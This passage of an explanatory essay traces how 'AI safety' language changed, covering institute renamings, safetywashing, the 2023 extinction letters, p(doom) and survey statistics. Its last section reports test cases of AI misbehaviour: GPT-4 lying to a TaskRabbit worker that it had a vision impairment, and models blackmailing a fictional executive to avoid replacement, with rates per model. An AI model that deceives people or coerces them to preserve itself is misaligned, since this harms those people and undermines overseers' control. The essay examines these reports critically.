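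The counts also don't distinguish between the kinds of safety OpenAI meant, so a sentence about superintelligence and one about protecting children each add one to the total. Neighbouring words help a little in telling them apart. In 2019 many mentions were of Safety Gym, a set of test environments for AI agents, while by 2023 and 2024 the word often appeared in phrases about risk and company committees. OpenAI also changed how it labelled its articles. It first filed its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* under "Safety & Alignment" and later under "Safety" alone.

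Word counts can mislead when a word has more than one meaning, as "policy" does. In reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it, a policy is the rule the program uses to choose its next action. OpenAI's articles used the word 143 times in 2017, mostly in phrases such as "policy gradient", a training method. The count fell to 10 in 2020 and rose to 122 in 2024, when typical phrases were "usage policy" and "policy proposals". OpenAI had probably started writing about different subjects. Wilfley and colleagues call the change semantic drift, but both meanings existed throughout, and engineers still use the technical one. Some of the rise in "safety" may also come from a change of subject.

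Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engaged in "ethics-washing", or using talk of ethics for its reputation without accepting real constraints. Their evidence does not establish this, because they did not compare OpenAI's words with its conduct, which they leave to later research, and because only 16 of the 424 website articles (3.8 percent) mentioned ethics. OpenAI's papers and reports mentioned it more often, in 17.2 percent of cases. These figures better support a milder claim, that OpenAI preferred to talk about safety rather than ethics when addressing the public.

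### Governments take up the name and drop it

Britain's AI Safety Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce and then became the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. The government relaunched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* quotes the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, as saying that a US AI Safety Institute would work "in lockstep" with Britain's.

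The early AI safety community's ideas had reached the UK government by 2023, when it published the institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. In the foreword, the minister quoted I. J. Good, who had written about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, as saying that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. But the document also listed biased outputs, privacy and discrimination among the subjects the institute would probably test, and included both safety and security in the institute's scope.

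On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said that its work "won't change". The same press release announced a new team on criminal misuse and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Readers can check his claim against the institute's later plans in *Our Research Agenda*, which the trade association techUK (2025) dates to 6 May.

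| Subject | Priorities in November 2023 | Agenda of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks and dangerous science | Included | Included |
| Loss of human control | Included | Included, under "autonomous systems" |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Included | Included, under "human influence" |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Not among the six risk areas |
| Crime | Mainly cybercrime | A separate risk area |
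| Child sexual abuse images | Not among the four priorities | An "emerging area" |

Most of the work therefore continued under the new name, as Kyle had said, but the institute's remit no longer included bias. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in his department would deal with it. The 2023 document set out only what the institute expected to do, so the table cannot show how much research on bias stopped.

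The institute kept the AI-risk community's original concern. Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute built 50 test tasks to find out whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. It uses methods from nuclear power and aviation to map how people might lose control of AI. One is fault tree analysis, which traces a possible failure back to its causes. Khlaaf considers that method unsuitable for AI because engineers designed it for parts that fail at random. According to *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, one group works on the problem of systems that pursue harmful plans and "are not under human control". By February 2026 the AI Security Institute had funded 60 alignment projects, and total funding for the programme had reached £27 million. It still used the word "safety" in May 2026, when it announced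 a partnership with Microsoft to strengthen "frontier AI safety".

People worried about losing control of AI therefore kept their programme under a different name, while those who study discrimination lost a place in a well-funded institute. Critics also disliked what the new name suggested. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) pointed to the institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory and warned that using frontier models for national security carries serious risks.

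The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security. The new centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess foreign AI systems, oppose "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

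Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. The testing did continue, as MacKenzie says, but the list of tasks otherwise supports Carvao, because an agency that must also promote American industry has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings about it. Loss of control is not on the list, and a focus on "demonstrable" risks would tend to exclude it, since nobody can demonstrate a catastrophe in advance.

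The hosts also dropped "safety" from the summits' titles. The AI Safety Summit became the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026. In Paris the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. But each host chooses its own title, so the titles are a poor guide to content. Sixteen companies still signed Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, kept its name.

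### Safetywashing

If "safety" attracts money and approval, people have a reason to apply the word to work that makes AI no safer. Adam Scholl, a LessWrong user, called this "safetywashing" in 2022, by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate what they do for the environment. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave the word a narrower, testable meaning: presenting improvements in a model's general capabilities as progress on safety.

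They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, put them on a common scale, and combined them into a single capabilities score for each model. This score was a weighted sum, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the test scores.

Ren and colleagues then compared the models' capabilities scores with their scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to track progress. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 100 percent if the models rank in the same order on both and minus 100 percent if the order is exactly reversed.

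| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts; used in research on overseeing AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
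| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce that it had made AI safer. This would be misleading because, as the negative figures show, the same larger model would probably know more about biological weapons.

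The formula used to measure calibration can also make a more accurate model look better calibrated than it is. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is always 90 percent sure and right 90 percent of the time, while another is always 60 percent sure and right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, a common measure of error, is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second, so the first looks better calibrated. Across the language models, calibration had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy when measured by the Brier score, and a 20.1 percent correlation when measured by calibration error alone.

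Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons for safetywashing: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants. They did not measure how often any of these happens, and their correlations show where safetywashing would be easy, not how common it is. They do give one example, in which Google DeepMind used part of a bias test as a safety measure although the test's creators had meant that part only as a check on ordinary question-answering.

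Readers raised other objections in comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's summary on LessWrong. One argued that the correlations describe the history of AI more than the benchmarks themselves. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two could rise together without one causing the other. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing models with unusual amounts of safety training. A team member agreed that the figures depend on the models chosen and might not hold for later ones, but defended them as a practical first step in finding the problems that greater capability will not solve.

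This defence is reasonable for deciding what to research next, but it gives less support to the team's harsher conclusion that alignment theory is "counterproductive" as a guide to research. If a test of human preferences mostly measures capability, the test may be a poor measure of alignment.

### Attempts at a more precise name

Some people tried to separate the original concern from the other things "AI safety" had come to cover. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) proposed the term "existential safety", mainly for preventing human extinction. The paper focused on extinction rather than catastrophe in general because extinction is fairly concrete and almost everyone agrees that it would be bad. It treated self-driving car safety as a safety problem but not an existential one, though a solution that also worked for much more powerful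 systems could help with both. It added that questions of fairness and accountability might also become existential if AI systems came to govern important parts of the world.

Around 2022, Yudkowsky began using a blunter name, "AI notkilleveryoneism". Companies were unlikely to use such an ugly term for a product feature. It caught on among his readers and in jokes online, but governments and laboratories did not adopt it. "Existential safety" did a little better, and the Future of Life Institute has used it as a heading when grading AI companies.

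The precision that protected both new names from broadening also gave people outside the community less reason to use them. "AI safety" was already in job titles, course names and budgets, and a researcher who stopped using it would have lost access to some of them. Its vagueness also helped people work together, since someone worried about fraud and someone worried about extinction could both support an AI safety institute. Anyone who adopts "notkilleveryoneism" has to explain why AI might kill everyone, a claim most outsiders doubt.

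## Extinction estimates in the headlines: the 2023 letters and p(doom)

In 2023 newspapers and governments began to discuss openly whether AI could wipe out humanity. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November and a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March, so people could see AI's progress for themselves. Until then the idea of extinction by AI had spread mainly among researchers, donors and a few technology executives, whom Rogers would have called early adopters. By September the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission had both responded to it publicly.

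### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the first of 2023's two big open letters, at the end of March. The signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree quickly. They expressed their fears as questions about propaganda, lost jobs, "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and loss of control of civilisation. The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter. Much of the rest proposed policies, including new regulators, audits, watermarks on synthetic content and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

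Journalists had to shorten all this, and some changed its meaning. The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* kept a threshold but described it as the current version of ChatGPT. The German broadcaster DW dropped the threshold in *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) and reported that the signatories wanted AI developers to pause their work for six months. The signatories had written that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general.

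On 30 March Peter Doocy, a Fox News reporter, asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the signatories wanted. She replied that the administration had already addressed a number of their concerns in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles on safety, civil rights and civil liberties. Doocy then told her that an expert from Yudkowsky's institute predicted that without an indefinite pause on AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter from the room and from Jean-Pierre, who thanked him for the drama.

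The expert was Yudkowsky, who thought the pause letter asked for too little. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* printed more of his prediction. He expected everyone to die if somebody built "a superhumanly smart AI, under anything remotely like the current circumstances". Doocy's version left out the superhuman AI, so it sounded as if ordinary progress in AI would be fatal. Doocy also asked whether President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware. Neither Yudkowsky's prediction nor the letter depended on self-awareness, though it is the danger in many films.

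### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton was harder to laugh at. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for research on neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT. On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google and partly regretted his life's work. He had little to gain by attacking the technology he had spent his career developing. In Rogers's terms he was an opinion leader, whose technical competence was well established in the field.

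Hinton said he had expected AI to become smarter than people in 30 to 50 years or more, but now thought it might happen soon. One reason, he told the BBC, was that many copies of the same digital model can learn separately and instantly share what they learn. He compared this to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them has learned. He also worried that someone like Vladimir Putin might let robots set their own sub-goals, which might come to include getting more power.

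Hinton's views on what to do were less clear in the press. DW reported, from his *New York Times* interview, that scientists should not expand AI further until they understood whether they could control it. But he told the BBC that he did not think they should stop developing it, because the benefits would outweigh the risks in the shorter term and China would gain a big lead if America stopped. Readers could think he supported or opposed a pause, depending on which report they saw. DW also credited him with the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity", probably by mistake, since those exact words are in the pause letter, which he had not signed. Hinton corrected the suggestion that he had left Google to criticise it, as he thought the company had acted responsibly.

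### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with him and had also signed the pause letter.

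| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 600 words, with references | 22 words |
| Dangers | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by machines, loss of control | Extinction |
| Demand | A six-month pause on the largest systems, then regulation | That the risk be a global priority |
| Signatories | 31,810 signatures, through an open web form | Hundreds at first; organisers confirmed each one |
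| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None | All three |

The pause letter had far more signatures, but in the first days they included false names, such as the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. No leading laboratory paused. The shorter statement attracted the heads of three leading laboratories partly because it did not ask for any specific action, so both people who wanted to ban advanced AI and people racing to build it could sign.

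The single sentence was also easier to pass on accurately, because politicians could quote all of it, whereas anyone who mentioned the pause letter had to leave parts out. But it was this short because the organisers had left out how AI might cause extinction, how likely this is and what anyone should do about it. The fidelity model favours channels that can convey many ideas in depth. By that standard, the sentence was a poor way to spread the argument, though an excellent way to spread one claim. Even that claim shifted slightly in the organisers' own press release. The signatories had called for priority "alongside" nuclear war, but the headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is closer to a claim about its size.

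The organisers knew that the statement left things out. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that their preamble was more than twice as long as the statement itself. In the preamble, they explained that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that they wanted to make this easier. They were hoping for a preference cascade, in which people voice concerns they already hold once others do so. Many researchers had given substantial estimates of the probability of catastrophe in anonymous surveys before 2023, which is some evidence that they already had such concerns. However, a cascade is hard to distinguish from a change of opinion, and Hinton said that he had changed his mind.

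### How officials responded

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Five months later he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* contrasted Jean-Pierre's laughter in March with a new American research plan that called for work on the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". The statement cannot have caused this change, because the US government had published the plan on 23 May, a week before the statement. When a reporter asked Jean-Pierre about the statement, she did not laugh this time, but gave a generic answer that the country must first mitigate AI's risks if it wanted to seize the opportunities.

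Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, went furthest. In September she read the whole sentence to the European Parliament (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, 2023). She then urged members to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible and proposed an international panel on AI like the one that reports on climate science. The Act mostly concerned ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring and credit. She therefore used a warning about extinction to add urgency to a law her commission had drafted two years earlier for other reasons.

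Supporters hoped in *Statement on AI Extinction* that it would bring the risk further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can express without seeming extreme. By December, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023) had declared the risk "firmly" inside. This was the organisers' judgement of their own work, and ChatGPT, Hinton and the pause letter had also had an effect by then. Still, a president of the European Commission probably would not have read out such a sentence a year earlier.

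### p(doom)

Once officials took the risk seriously, interviewers wanted to know how large it was. The AI-risk community already had a shorthand for this, "p(doom)", meaning the probability of doom. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* in December 2023 that Tim Tyler, a Boston programmer, was using the term on LessWrong in 2009. Tyler deliberately left both the time scale and the definition of "doom" vague. The vagueness did little harm among people who could ask each other what they meant, and who often wrote several paragraphs to explain a number.

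In 2023 people in power began to face questions about their p(doom). Roose reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put his at 10 to 25 percent, and that Emmett Shear, who had just run OpenAI for a few days, put his at 5 to 50 percent. Lina Khan, who led the US Federal Trade Commission, said 15 percent. Journalists could put these figures in headlines and compare them between people. Answering made the executives seem candid without committing them to do anything differently.

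The figures are less comparable than they look. Amodei was estimating the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, including through people's deliberate misuse of AI. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes extinction "or similarly disastrous outcomes". Someone estimating only extinction will give a lower number. Hinton said in 2024 that he personally thought the risk was above 50 percent, but that he usually gave 10 to 20 percent to allow for the views of less worried colleagues.

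Two people can give very different answers without disagreeing about anything. Suppose Anna and Ben both think there is an 80 percent chance that someone will eventually build AI more capable than people, and a 40 percent chance that it will happen by 2050. If it does happen, they both think there is a 10 percent chance that the AI soon kills everyone, and a further 15 percent chance that people survive but soon lose control of their future permanently.

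| What counts as doom | If someone builds the AI | At any time | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 10% | 0.8 × 10% = 8% | 0.4 × 10% = 4% |
| Extinction or permanent loss of control | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% | 0.4 × 25% = 10% |

A person's p(doom) depends on which outcomes they count, over what period, and what they assume. Suppose Anna says 4 percent, meaning extinction by 2050, while Ben says 25 percent because he includes loss of control and assumes that someone builds the AI in question. A newspaper would present them as an optimist and a pessimist, although they answered different questions. Yudkowsky's prediction was about building superhuman AI under "current circumstances", so someone who shared it could still give a low p(doom) if they expected governments to step in.

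### "Half of AI researchers"

The most widely repeated statistic of 2023 was that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who had become well known through a Netflix documentary about social media, used it in a talk called "The AI Dilemma". They and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also used it in the *New York Times*, asking readers to imagine boarding a plane that half of its engineers thought had a 10 percent chance of crashing.

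The famous number comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, run by AI Impacts, a small research group close to the AI-risk community. Between June and August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021. It asked them for their "current best guesses" and received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17 percent. The number could have come from any of three questions in the survey.

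| What the question was about | Median answer | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people: chance that it is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | Respondents generally |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | A random subset; 149 answered |
| Chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes either of those outcomes | 10% | Another random subset; 162 answered |

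On the first question, 48 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent. On the third, at least half did, since the median was 10 percent. People who repeated the claim drew on both questions. Harris said in the talk that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction "from our inability to control AI" at 10 percent or more, as quoted in BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go*. This is the third question without the words about disempowerment. In an NBC interview, transcribed in *Video Link*, the presenter said that "nearly half" saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome like extinction, which is close to the first question. BroBible's headline left out the 10 percent, leaving only the claim that half of researchers believed AI could cause extinction.

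Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* was too harsh in calling the claim false, since about half of the people who answered did give such a number. But the claim is still a distortion. It changes disempowerment to death and half of those who answered to half of all researchers. It also omits the people who were not worried. A quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, and respondents on average put the chance of good outcomes at 50 percent and bad ones at 31 percent. The comparison with a plane is misleading too, because engineers can estimate the chance of a crash from tests and past flights, and most of these researchers had not built the systems in question.

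Only 162 people answered the question because AI Impacts showed each respondent a random selection of questions, to fit more into one survey. Some critics wrongly concluded that most respondents had skipped it. Because the selection was random, the 162 should resemble the rest of the respondents, but the small number does make the result less precise, by about 8 percentage points either way. The small sample may also help explain why the median was higher for the third question than for the second, although the third describes a narrower danger and so cannot be more probable. The other possible explanation is that a specific story about losing control makes catastrophe seem more likely.

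The low response rate is a more serious problem. If everyone who didn't answer the survey would have put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 10 percent, the true share of researchers who put it at 10 percent or more would be about 8 percent rather than 48. If all of them would have put it at 10 percent or more, the share would be about 91 percent. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the 2022 figures alone cannot narrow the range.

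The next survey offers some evidence on whether people who feared extinction were more likely to respond. In 2023 the group invited about 20,000 researchers from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, or 15 percent. Of four questions about extinction or a similar outcome, three had a median answer of 5 percent and one had a median of 10 percent. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, answered her critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of the people who answered any question reached the end. She also separated out respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part because they feared extinction, but their median was also 5 percent.

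This is good evidence that the 5 percent median did not come from worried people being more likely to respond. It is weaker evidence that the number is a meaningful estimate. People who have barely thought about a question may write 5 percent to mean "unlikely", and Grace says the forecasts are rough estimates. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics objected that asking about extinction in this way encourages the idea that AI threatens human survival. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, had declined to take part for that reason. Grace knew of a few such refusals but thought they were too rare to change the result.

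In the larger survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so "half" looks like the top of a range. Gizmodo reported that about 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not released the results when Grace wrote her reply. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed about 4,250 AI researchers for a study published in 2025, but only 4 percent of the people they contacted responded, so the study's greater size does not make it more representative. Overall, the evidence suggests that a typical AI researcher who answers such surveys expects AI to turn out well and gives something like extinction about a one in twenty chance.

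### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* among its evidence that AI poses profound risks. The paper's authors objected that the letter drew attention to imaginary digital minds and away from companies that were already exploiting workers and flooding the world with synthetic text. Many other researchers in AI ethics agreed and, as Bristow and colleagues record, feared that regulators and funders would be distracted. Talk of extinction may also benefit AI companies, because a warning that their product could end the world makes it sound powerful.

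A minister's time and a foundation's budget are scarce, so the usual reply that people can care about both is too simple. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) makes this reply when it calls the supposed competition a "false appearance of scarcity". Researchers can test whether worry is scarce in the way that time and money are.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or as a benefit, and then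 rated their concern about different risks. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants were already much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

These results are strong evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that frightening people about extinction makes them forget about bias. The samples were large, so a substantial loss of concern would probably have shown up. But participants answered right after reading a few headlines, whereas the public in 2023 read such headlines for months. The experiments also measured only what individuals worry about, while much of the objection is about what newspapers print, legislators debate and foundations fund.

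The argument that institutions were distracted relies mostly on examples. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and argue that the two 2023 letters drew policy towards speculative dangers and away from present ones. They cite von der Leyen's speech and SB 1047, a Californian bill, drafted with help from the Center for AI Safety, that would have required safety tests for the most advanced models. They also say that Vice-President Vance helped bring existential risk into American policymaking, which is odd because he told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

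Their other examples show that the idea of extinction influenced politicians, but not that it displaced other concerns. Von der Leyen used it to support a law about present harms. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed more than a dozen other AI bills, including several on deepfakes. Research money may be different, because a foundation that funds work on superintelligence cannot spend the same grant on a study of hiring software.

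## Laboratory tests reported as real events

News of AI misbehaving in tests gave people something more concrete to retell than arguments about future systems. This made the danger more observable in Rogers's sense. But the meaning of a test result depends on what the testers told the system, what they allowed it to do and which parts of the situation they invented, and a headline rarely has room for all of that.

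### The drone that "killed" its operator

On 1 June 2023, two days after the statement on extinction, news outlets reported that a military drone had turned on its operator in a simulation. The story came from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave in May at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. Two writers for the society summarised the talk in a blog post. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator...* quotes the post at length.

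In their summary, Hamilton described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator giving final approval for each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes refused approval, so the drone killed the operator. When the trainers deducted points for that, the drone instead destroyed the tower that transmitted the operator's orders.

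Some arithmetic shows why the story sounded plausible. Suppose each site is worth 10 points, the drone finds ten sites, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. The drone scores 70 if it obeys and 100 if it has no operator. If killing the operator carried a penalty of more than 30 points, the drone would lose points by doing so, but it would still gain 30 by destroying the tower. This works only if the drone earns points for forbidden strikes and can fire without approval. The War Zone, a defence news site, asked how a drone that needed approval for lethal strikes could have attacked without it.

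Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* had "simulated" in its headline from the start, but the editors evidently feared that readers would miss it. At 8:37 that evening they put quotation marks around "Kills" and stressed that nobody had died. They added a denial from the Air Force just before 1 a.m. and a correction from Hamilton at 7:30 a.m. Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force had "never run that experiment", he said, but did not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

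Neither the attack nor the simulation had happened, so journalists had not mistaken one for the other. The mistake seems to have been Hamilton's. An Air Force spokesperson told Vice that people had taken his comments out of context, but the society's writers quoted him as saying "We were training it in simulation", which is hard to read as anything but a claim that the simulation took place.

The story kept circulating after it was corrected. *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator* (Tuquero, 2023), a PolitiFact fact check, examined an Instagram video posted on 2 June, the day the society published Hamilton's correction. The speaker still presented the simulations as real and said that one drone "had a mind of its own". *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), by the British fact-checking organisation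 Full Fact, also investigated the claim.

The correction greatly changes the conclusion. A trained system finding this strategy by itself, even in a simulation, would have been an experimental result, but a thought experiment can show only that a badly designed scoring rule would reward the strategy, which researchers had argued for years. Vice compared the story to the popular version of the paperclip maximizer.

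### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit run by Paul Christiano, test whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without help. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) summarises one episode in a few lines. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

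The Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, later published a much fuller transcript, *The TaskRabbit example*, because the episode had received more attention than it expected. The transcript shows how much of the work humans did.

| Part of the episode | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The plan to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service | Researchers, in the opening instructions |
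| A TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 | Researchers |
| The job description and the offer of $20 | GPT-4 |
| Typing and clicking in the browser | A researcher, following GPT-4's commands |
| The idea of asking the same worker to solve a CAPTCHA | A researcher's hint |
| The false claim of a vision impairment | GPT-4 |

After the worker had opened the account, GPT-4 tried to log in, met another CAPTCHA and wrote that it could delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself. Only then did the researcher give the hint, replacing GPT-4's text to point out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The attempt still failed because the last puzzle had expired by the time GPT-4 had given the worker five stars and a 10 percent tip and returned to the login page.

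News stories made the model sound more independent than it was. Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human* got the order of events wrong, since the worker had finished the original job and solved one CAPTCHA before asking about robots. But the article warned that some details were unclear and reported that the testers had found GPT-4 "ineffective" at replicating itself. The headline of The Independent's *‘No, I’m not a robot’* accurately said that the model "tricks worker into thinking it is human". Futurism's *I'm Not a Robot* called the episode a terrifying example of an algorithm escaping human control, although a human carried out every browser command the model gave.

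These journalists could not have known about the hint, because OpenAI had left it out of its summary. Later writers made the model seem to act even more on its own initiative. Boing Boing's *AI is either going to save us or kill us or both* (2024) quotes a *New Yorker* passage in which an AI, blocked from a website by a CAPTCHA, hires a human as a "work-around". In *Why we should ban AI that pretends to be human* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari mentioned the prompt to reason out loud but left out the instruction to hire someone. He concluded that GPT-4 had the equivalent of a "theory of mind", meaning that it could work out how things look to another person and use this to manipulate them.

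The missing details matter a lot for claims about autonomy, because neither the idea of hiring a person nor the idea of going back to him came from GPT-4. They matter less for claims about deception, because nobody told GPT-4 to lie about being a robot, and it wrote down its reason before doing so. But the researchers had given it the name Mary Brown to use, so it was already posing as a person when the worker asked.

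### Blackmail at a fictional company

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a long document about the model and the tests run on it. *Agentic Misalignment*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes the passage that journalists picked up. In one test, Anthropic gave the model emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and the model often threatened to reveal the affair.

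PC Gamer's headline was *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail in 84 percent of rollouts*. "Rollouts" is a technical term for runs of a test. A reader who didn't know the term could not tell from the headline that Anthropic had invented the engineer and the affair.

The next month Anthropic published a fuller account, *Agentic Misalignment*, covering 16 models from several companies. Each model played "Alex", an AI that managed email at a fictional firm and had instructions to serve American interests. Alex learned from the emails that the firm was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive called Kyle planned to replace Alex that day with an AI that shared this outlook, and that Kyle was having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times for each model.

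| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic | 51% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% |

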